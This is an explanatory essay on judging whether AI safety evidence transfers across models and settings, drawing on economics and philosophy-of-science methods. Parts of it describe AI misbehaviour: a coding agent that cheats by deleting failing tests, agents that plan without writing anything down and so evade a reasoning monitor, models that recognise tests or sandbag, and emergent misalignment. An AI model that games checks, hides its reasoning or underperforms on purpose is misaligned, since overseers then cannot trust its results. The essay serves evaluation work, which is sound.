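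Another common measure of variation, **I²**, is the share of the variation that isn't due to chance. It is 93% in the example of the five models (127 / 136). In Vivalt's data, it was 96% for cash payments and enrolment, even though that was one of the most predictable combinations. The studies were so precise that even modest real differences made up nearly all of the variation. Vivalt therefore recommends τ² for predictions about a new setting. A panel that sees only a high I² can't tell whether the effect ranges from 11 to 13 points or from −4 to 24.

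Vivalt also tried to explain the differences using the study characteristic that fitted best for each programme and outcome. For deworming and children's weight, this cut τ² by about two-thirds, but there were only nine studies, and choosing the best-fitting of several characteristics makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. For cash payments and enrolment, with 36 studies, it cut τ² by about a fifth.

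A prediction interval assumes that the new setting resembles a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested that assumption using 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million American households. The company Opower ran the trials to test letters that compared households' energy use with their neighbours'.

Every trial found a saving, from 0.5% to 2.6% of electricity use. Households at the first ten sites saved about 1.7% on average, but those at the next 101 saved 1.26%. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the later average, and the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, or a third to a half above the true figure. Nationwide, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million a year.

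This is **site selection bias**: the places that adopt or test a programme first are also those where it works unusually well. Utilities in environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with the heaviest users, who had the most to save. This bias can arise without bad faith, since it makes sense to start where a programme will do the most good.

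Statistical adjustment didn't solve the problem. Homes with electric heating saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more of them, so one of Allcott's methods raised its forecast for those sites. This made the forecast less accurate. Trials are still useful, though, because randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself.

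AI safety researchers also choose which models to start with, as Chen and colleagues did when they picked those with the most room to improve. A panel should ask how the researchers chose their models and whether they tried others first.

The same programme can also give different results when a different organisation runs it. Trials in western Kenya and India had found that extra teachers on short-term contracts raised pupils' test scores. *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012) describes a larger trial that covered all eight Kenyan provinces and compared a programme run by an international charity with one run by the Ministry of Education. The trial included 192 government primary schools and ran from 2010 to 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*.

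*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports that teachers hired by the charity raised test scores significantly, while teachers on identical government contracts had no effect. Observable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier paper by the researchers, attributes it to implementation problems and to political forces triggered by the expansion.

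This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between separate studies, because both versions ran at the same time in the same trial. The result also fits a wider pattern. The journal version of the study of aid programmes (Vivalt, 2020) found smaller effects when governments ran the programmes than when academics or charities did, even after allowing for sample size.

An AI company may have a similar gap between the researchers who invented a training method and the product team that applies it under a deadline. The people who carry out an intervention are therefore part of its setting, and a rating should include who they were.

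### The overlap rule in education

The US Department of Education's *Selecting Evidence-Based Practices for Tiers 1, 2, and 3* requires top-tier evidence for a school district to come from studies that resemble the district in both population and setting. Second-tier evidence has to match on only one of these, and third-tier evidence doesn't have to match on either. The other requirements, such as those for study design and sample size, still apply.

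One programme can therefore have different ratings for different readers. Suppose all the good trials of a reading programme took place in city schools with many pupils still learning English. A similar city district can treat the evidence as top-tier. A rural district with similar pupils matches the trials on population but not setting, so the evidence is second-tier there. A flow chart from CADRE, an American network for education researchers, puts this check last and labels it "District-specific context".

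A clearinghouse for AI safety could do most of the rating in the same way and leave users to compare their own case with the trials. For a filter, the population might be the people who send requests, and the setting might be the model and what it can do. If all the trials involved adult customers of a shop's chatbot, a bank with a similar chatbot would match on both. If the bank instead used the filter on an agent that can move customers' money, it would match only on population.

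The second tier seems too high in that case, because a filter that stops rude answers may do nothing about a fraudulent transfer. The rule also relies on visible similarities, which may not be the ones that matter. Opower's early sites looked like a good basis for predicting results at later ones, but the predictions were too high. A panel could keep the rule as a first screen but require a matching setting whenever the setting determines how much harm a failure can do.

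### Average, downgrade, split or limit the claim

Once a panel has an idea of why the results differ, it has four main options:

| Option | When to use it | What it would mean for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average the results | One decision covers all the settings, in known proportions | A 12-point reduction, if people use the five models equally |
| Lower the rating | The effects really differ and nobody knows why | Less certainty about any claim that covers all models |
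| Split the rating | The difference passes the subgroup checks, and readers know which group they are in | Not justified yet |
| Add a scope statement | The evidence is sound for some settings and missing for others | A claim about the tested models only |

An average suits a regulator who must require the method for every model or for none. Even then, the panel should weight each model by how much people use it. Suppose the model that got worse handles 80% of all conversations and the other four handle 5% each. The average reduction per conversation is then zero:

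0.80 × (−4) + 0.05 × (24 + 20 + 16 + 4) = 0

An average is little use to a company with one model, which will get its own model's effect, whatever the average is.

Lowering the rating, as GRADE does for inconsistent results, is right when the claim has to stay broad. The lower rating warns readers not to rely on the average, but it doesn't show whether their model is more like the first or the fifth.

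Splitting the rating by setting gives readers the most useful answer if the split is correct, but a wrong split will lead them to rely on the method where it fails or ignore it where it works. The split also has to be based on something readers can observe before they decide whether to use the method, so a rating for "models that respond well to the method" would not help them.

A **scope statement** is the part of a rating that says for which systems, tasks and conditions it holds. Most AI safety ratings will need one, because researchers have usually tested only a few models. For the five models, it might read:

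> The method reduced failures by more than five points in models A, B and C. Any benefit in model D was small or absent, and model E did not improve. All five tests used English text conversations, and the method's inventors did the training. The effect in other models is unknown and could be harmful.

A panel's statement should include the failures along with the successes. Writing only "works in models A, B and C" makes a local result look as if it held in every setting tested. The panel should also avoid extending the claim to "models like A, B and C", because that is a subgroup claim and needs to pass the same checks as any other.

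### A safety instruction in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by medical treatment, reports that an instruction meant to improve AI agents' behavior did so in English but made it worse in Japanese and some other languages. If this is right, companies that rely on safety tests in English could misjudge how safe their systems are in most of the world's languages, so the paper is worth checking carefully.

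Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, ran 1,584 simulations. In each one, ten AI agents played residents of a closed facility for 15 turns, while the people in charge made increasingly coercive sexual and violent demands. Some, all or none of the agents received a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and treat everyone with respect. The main outcome was an index of "collective pathology", made from three shares of the agents' messages:

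index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective language

Fukui put the shares on a common scale before adding them up. A program counted keywords for the last two, and classed a message as containing private thoughts if the message had text in brackets or between asterisks.

The reversal first appeared in an experiment with 150 simulations, all using Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with groups in which no agent had the instruction, groups in which all ten had it scored 1.84 standard deviations lower on the index in English and 0.77 higher in Japanese. A rough test of interaction gives a z of about 4.5, so the gap between the two languages is very unlikely to be due to chance.

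The evidence that the instruction made things worse in Japanese is much weaker. The p-value for that result alone is 0.038, and Fukui hadn't predicted it. The abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, but the methods section describes this one as exploratory. A later experiment with the same model also found a rise in Japanese, of 0.53, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

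The next study covered 16 languages with 1,174 simulations, again using only Llama. The index rose in eight languages, including Dutch, French, Arabic and Chinese, and fell in the other eight. An instruction that had no effect in any language would probably also split the languages about evenly. Fukui then grouped the languages by the direction of their results, which guarantees that the two groups will look different. Across all the simulations in the group where the index rose, the trend was not statistically significant, but in the other group the instruction did reduce the index.

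The size of the rise is also in doubt. The supplement gives the average index for Japanese as 0.213 without the instruction and 0.426 with it, a rise of 0.21, but lists the change as 0.77. Across the eight languages, the listed changes average 0.85, but the average rise calculated from the index values is only 0.19. Another table in the supplement also gives 0.19, so the smaller figure is probably right.

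The biggest problem is that the index includes private thoughts, which account for the entire difference between the two groups of languages. Sexual content fell by about the same amount in both groups, and protective language rose slightly in both. The agents in the eight "backfire" languages therefore did a little better on the two parts of the index that most people would call safety, but they wrote more private thoughts, marked by brackets or asterisks. Fukui interprets this as withdrawal, by analogy with patients in group therapy. It could equally be a model writing down its doubts about a coercive demand, which few developers would count as harm.

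The last study repeated the English and Japanese comparison on two other models, with ten simulations per condition. The table shows how much the index changed, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 (−3.24 to −1.06) | +0.77 (0.06 to 1.92) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 (−2.38 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−1.27 to 0.37) |
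| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (−1.64 to 0.21) | −0.14 (−1.10 to 0.68) |

The English results improve in all three models, although the improvement isn't significant in Qwen. The Japanese reversal appears only in Llama, and the average of the three Japanese results is close to zero. Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to Llama, but that isn't certain. A rough test of interaction for Japanese gives a z of 2.1 between Llama and GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 between Llama and Qwen, so a larger study might find smaller differences between the models.

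The language of the instruction may matter too. The agents always received it in English, even when they talked in Japanese. Llama may follow an instruction less well when it has to switch languages, and translating the instruction might remove the problem. Fukui acknowledges this and notes that the experiments didn't test a Japanese instruction in a Japanese conversation.

A panel could reasonably give moderate certainty to the claim that the instruction improves the index in English in this scenario, and very low certainty to the claim that it makes agents less safe in other languages. Its scope statement might read:

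> The instruction was tested on three models in one fictional scenario and was always written in English. The index improved in English in all three models. In Japanese, it worsened in one model and showed no clear change in the other two. Results for the other 14 languages come from one model and depend on how private thoughts are interpreted.

A company with Japanese users shouldn't drop its safety instruction because of this paper. It should run the missing comparison on its own model, with the instruction in both languages, and have Japanese speakers judge whether the agents went along with the demands.

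## Reasoning from tested systems to an untested one

A test on the target system is usually the best evidence about it, but a company can't always run one. The model may still be in training, the harm may be too dangerous to provoke, or a full trial may cost more than the decision is worth. Someone then has to reason from the systems that researchers have tested.

A hypothetical study tests a monitor for coding models. The monitor is a second AI model that reads the coding model's written reasoning and stops the work if it finds a plan to cheat, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. It lowers the share of tasks on which the coding model successfully cheats by 30 percentage points for short requests and by 5 for long tasks. A software company wants to use the monitor on a newer agent that works for hours at a time and can access the internet.

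### A procedure for judging transfer

A panel could work through the question like this:

1. Name the source system and the target system, including versions, tools and users.
2. List the differences between them.
3. Write down, step by step, how the intervention produces its effect.
4. Name the conditions that each step needs. These are the **support factors**.
5. Check whether each support factor is present in the target.
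6. Run the cheapest test that could show that the finding doesn't transfer.

The first step is harder than it sounds because three departments may use "the company's agent" with different instructions and tools, and the monitor may work in only one department.

For the second step, seven differences are worth checking every time:

| Difference | Source | Target | How it could weaken the monitor |
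|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | The agent may cheat in ways the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Training data | Code up to 2024 | Newer data, with articles about monitors | The agent may know what monitors look for |
| Post-training (training after a model has learned to predict text) | Examples of good answers | Long reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Its reasoning may be terse or hard to read |
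| Language | English | English and Japanese | The monitor may miss plans in Japanese |
| Tools | A code editor | An editor, email and the internet | The agent may do harm before anyone can stop it |
| Length of tasks | Up to ten minutes | Up to eight hours | The plan may be scattered over thousands of lines |
| Ability to recognise a test | Rare | Frequent | The agent may behave better in trials than in use |

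Any two systems differ in thousands of other ways, but the third step narrows down which differences to consider. The monitor helps only if the agent writes its plan down, the monitor recognises it, the software stops the agent in time, and the engineers leave the monitor switched on. A difference that affects none of these conditions, such as the brand of processor, can be ignored.

The support factors follow from the same four events. The agent must be unable to plan a complicated cheat without writing it out. The monitor must be able to read all of the agent's reasoning, in whatever language it appears. The agent must not be able to do anything irreversible before the check finishes. False alarms must be rare enough that busy engineers don't turn the monitor off, a condition that has nothing to do with the agent and is easy to forget.

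### Where the idea of support factors comes from

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie set out the idea in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A good trial can establish that a policy made a difference in the places studied, given everything else that was true there. Predicting that it will work somewhere else also requires knowing that it can play the same causal role there and that the support factors (the other conditions it needs in order to work) are present, and a better trial in the original place doesn't establish either.

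One of their examples is class size. A large randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes statewide, and the results were disappointing. Smaller classes need more teachers and rooms. The schools in the Tennessee trial had enough of both, but California needed thousands of new teachers almost at once. It hired many who weren't fully qualified and took over space that schools had used for other things. The Tennessee trial was sound, but its result depended on a supply of good teachers that California didn't have.

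A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition, provided extra food, and appeared to reduce malnutrition among children. A similar project in Bangladesh did little. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers didn't reach the people who controlled the food. Cartwright and Hardie point out that the Indian project could have supported a more general claim, that it helps to teach whoever controls a child's food, which might well have held in Bangladesh.

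The general claim is that a monitor helps if it watches the place where an agent works out its plans. The agent in the study planned in its written reasoning, but another system might plan in a private notes file or in messages between several agents. A general claim is more likely to hold in the new system but gives less practical guidance, because someone still has to find out where that system plans.

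Support factors also add up quickly. If each of the monitor's four is 90% likely to be present in the target, and they are independent, the chance that all four are present is only about 66%:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

A panel that asks only whether the systems are "broadly similar" will tend to miss this, since each factor looks safe when considered alone.

### Steel's circle

The fifth step requires some knowledge of the target, which creates a logical difficulty. Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, discusses it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott describes the book's main subject as whether and when a causal claim about one context can be extended to a different one.

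Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they can't test them on people. To know that rats are a good guide, they need to know that the chemical acts the same way in rats and people. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats. Steel calls this the **extrapolator's circle**.

*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, holds that anyone who argues from animals to humans must explain both how the argument can work even though animals and humans differ in ways that matter, and how to choose a suitable animal with only limited information about humans. The paper argues that earlier accounts don't do this well enough and proposes **comparative process tracing**, the method that Steel also defends.

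In comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the tested system, stage by stage. They then compare it with the untested one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. It often makes sense to start near the end of the chain, because an early difference that matters should produce a difference later on. If the systems match at a late stage, there is no need to check every stage before it.

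Steel applies this to aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a form that damages DNA, which enzymes then neutralise. Mice neutralise this form very efficiently, but rats and humans don't. Comparing the species at this one stage is enough to suggest that rats are the better guide to humans, without testing the poison on people.

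The monitor's alarm is a late stage. If the monitor raises the alarm equally often when the old model and the new agent cheat, differences in their training data don't matter much. The shortcut fails if the target can bypass the stage that the panel checks. An agent that can plan without writing anything down might set off the alarm every time it writes out a plan to cheat, and still cheat undetected the rest of the time.

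The method also needs a known mechanism. Biologists have an advantage because rats and humans inherited much of their biochemistry from common ancestors. Social policy has fewer stable mechanisms, and if nobody has tried a policy in a place, there is no process there to trace. *What's successful extrapolation* (Khosrowi, 2021) builds on Steel's circle and argues that some of these inferences are substantially harder than others.

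In AI safety, filters, monitors and access rules are probably the easier cases, because people designed them and can list their stages. Training methods are harder. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had to write a rationale for each method they tried, but an untested rationale is weak evidence of how a method works. A panel can fill in the third step for the monitor in an afternoon. For the deception method, the panel would mostly be guessing, so it should rely more on direct tests.

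### The cheapest test that could refute transfer

AI companies have an advantage over toxicologists here, because they can copy an agent and test the copy. They can therefore learn something about the target system with little effort, and this may be enough to reject the claim that a finding carries over, without running a full trial.

The quickest check takes an hour and doesn't require running the monitor. An engineer opens 20 records of the agent's work and looks for written reasoning that a person can follow. If there isn't any, the monitor has nothing to read, and no further checks are needed.

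If the reasoning is there, the engineers can instruct a copy of the agent to cheat on 20 long tasks and count the alarms. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of instructed cheating on long tasks in the original study. (The drop in successful cheating could still be small, because catching a plan doesn't always prevent harm.) If the monitor were just as good on the new agent, it would catch 12 or fewer of the 20 only about 3% of the time, so a result that low would be a good reason to conclude that the finding doesn't carry over.

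A pass is much weaker evidence. If the monitor catches 16 of the 20, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 60%, and an agent instructed to cheat may write more openly than one that cheats without being told to. The panel should decide before the test what result would make it drop the claim, just as it fixes its other rules in advance.

The test must also measure the same property in the new system. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that nobody can assume a questionnaire validated on people still measures the same property when a model answers it. The same problem can arise when a test is moved from one model to another. Lin cites a case in which researchers relabelled two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed. In other studies,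 changes to the format of a prompt changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A panel should therefore repeat even a small test in a few different formats, because a result that depends on the format is weak evidence of whether a finding will carry over.

A model that recognises the test is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also thinks models could "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse during a test. Engineers can hide some test tasks in the agent's ordinary work and have people audit a sample of the real tasks. If the agent cheats on 2% of obvious tests and 10% of audited real tasks, the panel should give the obvious tests little weight.

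### The transport formula

Some differences between source and target call for arithmetic rather than a new test. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities. The New York result is then an average of the results for each age group, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

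P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The star marks New York, and "do(x)" means that the researchers set the treatment themselves instead of observing who chose it. Using the formula requires an experiment in Los Angeles but only the age distribution of the population in New York.

For the monitor, the groups are types of task, and the company can find the share of each type in its own logs. If 80% of its tasks are short requests and 20% are long, the expected reduction in successful cheating is:

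0.80 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 = 25 points

If the mix is the other way round, it is:

0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 10 points

The monitor and the model are the same in both cases. A study that reported only its average of, say, 25 points would mislead a company whose agent mostly does long tasks. The company could correct the figure only if the researchers had published the results for each type of task.

The groups have to reflect whatever changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skills, which vary with age but don't influence the treatment or the outcome. The result from Los Angeles needs adjustment if New Yorkers' language skills differ because New Yorkers are older, but not if they differ because New Yorkers learn the language younger. The data on treatment, outcome and language skills can look the same in both situations, so choosing the right formula requires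 knowing why the cities differ.

A company could easily make this mistake by sorting its tasks by prompt length. Suppose that every short prompt in the study led to a short job, but half of the company's short prompts, such as "fix the login page", set off hours of work. The monitor's effect on the company's short prompts is then the average of 30 points for short jobs and 5 for long ones, or 17.5 points. If 80% of the company's prompts are short, the overall reduction is 15 points instead of the 25 that the formula predicts.

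The intervention can also change the mix. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a biological marker, such as a cholesterol level, that the treatment alters. The correct weights are then the shares after treatment. Suppose the agent cheats successfully on 40% of short requests and 50% of long tasks without the monitor, and on 10% and 45% with it. If 80% of the work is short requests, the monitor cuts the overall rate from 42% to 17%. But if the monitor makes the engineers so confident that they switch to 80% long tasks, the rate will be 38%, only four points below where it started, even though the monitor works as well on each type of work as it did in the study.

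To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw **selection diagrams**. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marks each place where the two populations may differ. For the monitor, a square points to the type of task, because the company has a different mix. No square points to cheating, which represents the assumption that the monitor has the same effect on tasks of the same type. If squares point to everything, the two systems have no known mechanism in common and no finding can transfer. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes such a diagram and produces the right formula whenever one exists.

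Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper may warn that its results might not hold in other models, but this warning is hard to use, even though it is unlikely to be wrong. A panel should instead ask what would have to be true for the result to hold in a particular system, so that people can argue about whether it is true.

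### When the model itself changes

The calculations above account for the software company's different tasks but not its new agent. The formula is valid only if the monitor is as effective on each type of task as it was before, and the company doesn't know whether it is. Suppose the new agent often plans without writing anything down, and the true reductions are 10 points on short requests and zero on long tasks. With 80% short requests, the overall reduction is 8 points, but the formula still gives 25.

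The selection diagram now has a square pointing to cheating, and reweighting the old results cannot correct for this. The company needs to know the monitor's effect on the new agent for each type of task. As in Steel's circle, it can learn this only by experimenting on that agent.

The formula remains useful when the model stays the same and only its users or tasks change. It can also show how wrong the old results could be without changing the decision. Suppose a company needs an overall reduction of at least five points and pessimistically assumes that the monitor does nothing on long tasks. If 80% of its tasks are short, the reduction on those has to be at least 6.25 points, since 0.80 × 6.25 = 5. The original 30-point reduction could therefore shrink by nearly four-fifths and still be enough. If only 20% of the tasks are short, the reduction on those has to be at least 25 points, so it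 could shrink by no more than one-sixth. A company with 80% short tasks can probably go ahead after a small test, while one with 20% needs a much better test.

### What success in several models proves

A result that has held in many models seems more likely to hold in the next one. How much more likely depends on how many models researchers tested and how they picked them.

Suppose they draw models at random from some large group, and the monitor succeeds in every one, where success means a reduction of at least five points. Let p be the share of all models in the group for which it would succeed. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

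pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all successful | 95% lower bound on the share of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a monitor that fails in nearly half of all models. To be 95% confident that it works in at least 95% of them, researchers would need 59 successes out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if it fails once. With four successes out of five, they could be 95% confident only that it works in at least 34% of models.

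The lower bound is a pessimistic estimate, not the best guess. After five successes, someone who began by thinking every value of p equally likely would put the chance of success in a sixth model at 6/7, or 86%. That starting point is rather generous, but the company may reasonably act on the best guess if a failure would do little harm, and should use the lower bound if a failure could be a disaster.

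Researchers rarely choose models at random. They use the ones they can download and afford to run, which are usually smaller and older than the model a company is about to release. An intervention can therefore work in every model tested even though its benefit shrinks as models get larger. Suppose the monitor reduces cheating by 30 points in a model with 1 billion parameters, and by 25, 20, 15 and 10 points in models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion. That is five successes out of five, but if the trend continues, the benefit will disappear at 64 billion. A prediction interval would take into account the size of each effect, which a count of successes ignores, but it would still miss the trend unless the panel included model size in the calculation.

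Models are also related to each other. Developers adapt many models from the same base model, train on much of the same text, and copy each other's methods. Five models that share a base may share whatever makes the monitor work, in which case testing all five is close to testing one of them five times.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 50% chance that the five models always succeed or fail together, and a 50% chance that they are independent. The chance of five successes is then:

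0.5 × p + 0.5 × p⁵

If the models are related in this way, a monitor that works in only about 10% of models would still produce five successes 5% of the time, so the lower bound on the share of models in which it works falls from 55% to 10%. A monitor that works in 55% of models would produce five successes about 30% of the time, compared with 5% if the models were unrelated. Three models from three developers may well be better evidence than ten from one.

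This applies to claims about models in general. If the target belongs to the same family as the tested models, their similarity helps, because the target probably shares whatever they have in common. A company can therefore learn a good deal about a new model from earlier models in the same line, as long as the new one hasn't lost the feature that made the intervention work. Measured transfer results are a better guide to how often that happens than any of these formulas.

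### A support factor that may not last

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers the models the company had on 15 July. In one section, the company argues that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Its later claims cover how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards such as monitoring would stop them.

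Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

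A panel should treat the review as informed expert opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The model's limited capability is a support factor for most of the safeguards, though it isn't an intervention itself. A monitor works better when the model can't fool it, and a locked-down computer is more secure when the model can't find a way out. If a more capable successor lacks these limitations, the risk can be much higher even if the company keeps every safeguard the same.

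Invented numbers make the size of the problem clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that it is capable of covert catastrophic harm, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop such a model. If these are independent, the risk is:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If the successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times higher, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. In practice the safeguards would probably be less effective, so the increase could be larger.

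The conclusion might have transferred better if it had rested on the model's alignment instead of its limited capability. If researchers had good evidence that a training method made models reliably honest, they could at least use the method on the successor and check whether it still worked. A developer trying to build a more capable model can't preserve limited capability in the same way.

The models' limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published two weeks after the misalignment review and drew on far more internal data. It agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's accompanying analysis concluded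 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of the conclusions matched his own and that the company had redacted a lot. The redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of its experience with its earlier models, which assumes that findings from those models carry over to the new one. Suppose a developer has ten earlier models and found nothing seriously wrong with any of them. Even if they were a random sample, the bound would be 74%, so up to about a quarter of similar models could still be misaligned. A developer's own earlier models are more relevant than unrelated ones, but a new model differs from them most in capability, which is where the reviewers think the safety came from. The experience is also evidence only if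 the developer would have noticed a problem. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the possibility that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment.

Anthropic has tried to make such a conclusion cover models that didn't exist yet. Its pilot report in 2025 argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. That is a sensible thing to attempt, since nobody can write a full report for every small update. For the July 2026 models, the scope should depend on the support factor that the reviewers identified:

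> This rating assumes that the model cannot carry out long, harmful tasks without detection. It does not apply if a model does clearly better than the July 2026 models on tests of that ability, or if there is good reason to think the model is hiding what it can do.

A date or a model name would be easier to check, but within months a successor under the same name could be far more capable. The last condition is the hardest, because the tests meant to show when the support factor has gone are less reliable with a model that can recognise them. The developer should therefore set the limit well below the level at which it expects the safeguards to fail.

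## What tests across several AI systems have found

A panel that can't test an intervention on the target system can look at how often similar findings have carried over before. Researchers have tested a handful of interventions on two to 36 models each. In each case, it helps to ask whether the effect's direction, its size, or only the mechanism behind it carried over, and whether the researchers adjusted the intervention for each new model.

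### A method or a setting

Steering shows why the adjustment matters. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A **steering vector** is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as honesty. They usually make one by averaging the activations for examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average for examples that don't. They then choose which layer to add it to and how strongly.

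In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. A function vector is meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples in the prompt. One measure of success was reaching 90% of the accuracy the model gets with five worked examples. With the default settings from the original research, 20% of the combinations of model and task passed. When the researchers searched for the best strength and number of model components for each combination, 52% passed.

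A **setting** is the particular choice that worked, such as a strength of 2 at layer 15, and a **method** is the procedure for finding it. The 20% roughly measures how often the setting transferred, since the researchers still picked the best layer each time, and the 52% measures how often the method did. Retuning an intervention for a new model therefore transfers the method and gives no reason to expect that the old setting would have worked.

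To retune a steering vector, a company needs access to the inside of its model, time for the search, and a test that measures the harm it wants to prevent. It may have no such test for hidden sabotage, in which case only a setting that transfers unchanged is useful. Part of the rise from 20% to 52% is probably luck, since Da Silva and colleagues tried 64 combinations of strength and component count at each layer and seem to have scored them on the same 50 word pairs per task.

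### Size

Data filtering, which removes dangerous material from a model's training data, provides the best evidence that a benefit carries over to models of different sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and trained models across a hundredfold range of scale. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models were about as weak on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

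The direction carried over and the effect increased, whereas a panel usually has to worry about the opposite. It is less certain whether knowledge of weapons behaves like knowledge of medicine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to testing the real problem by filtering out documents that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and estimates that its main classifier used only 0.83% of the computing power used for training. The method adds little computation for a developer starting a new model, but it can't help one who has already trained a model on the documents.

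Steering does not consistently work better or worse in larger models. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two OLMo models in 16 combinations of method and dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in eight, the 32-billion-parameter model did significantly better in two, and the other six were inconclusive. In the Pythia family, however, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. The results may both be right, because the OLMo test also measured whether the text stayed coherent and varied, and its smaller model was about the size of the largest Pythia model tested.

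Steering still has an effect in larger models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a positive effect in all five models it tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters. On the paper's scale, the effect ranged from 4.5 in a Llama model to 22.9 in a Gemma model. From these results, a company could reasonably have predicted a positive effect in a sixth model, but its estimate of the size could easily have been wrong by a factor of five.

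Two large studies appear to conflict on how model size relates to **emergent misalignment**, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit in training, such as writing insecure code, and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. Across the 12 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

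Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation between a model's size and how misaligned it became. They scored misalignment from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). Gemma 3 scored 0.217 with 4 billion parameters and 0.220 with 12 billion, while Qwen3 scored 0.236 with 8 billion and 0.197 with 32 billion.

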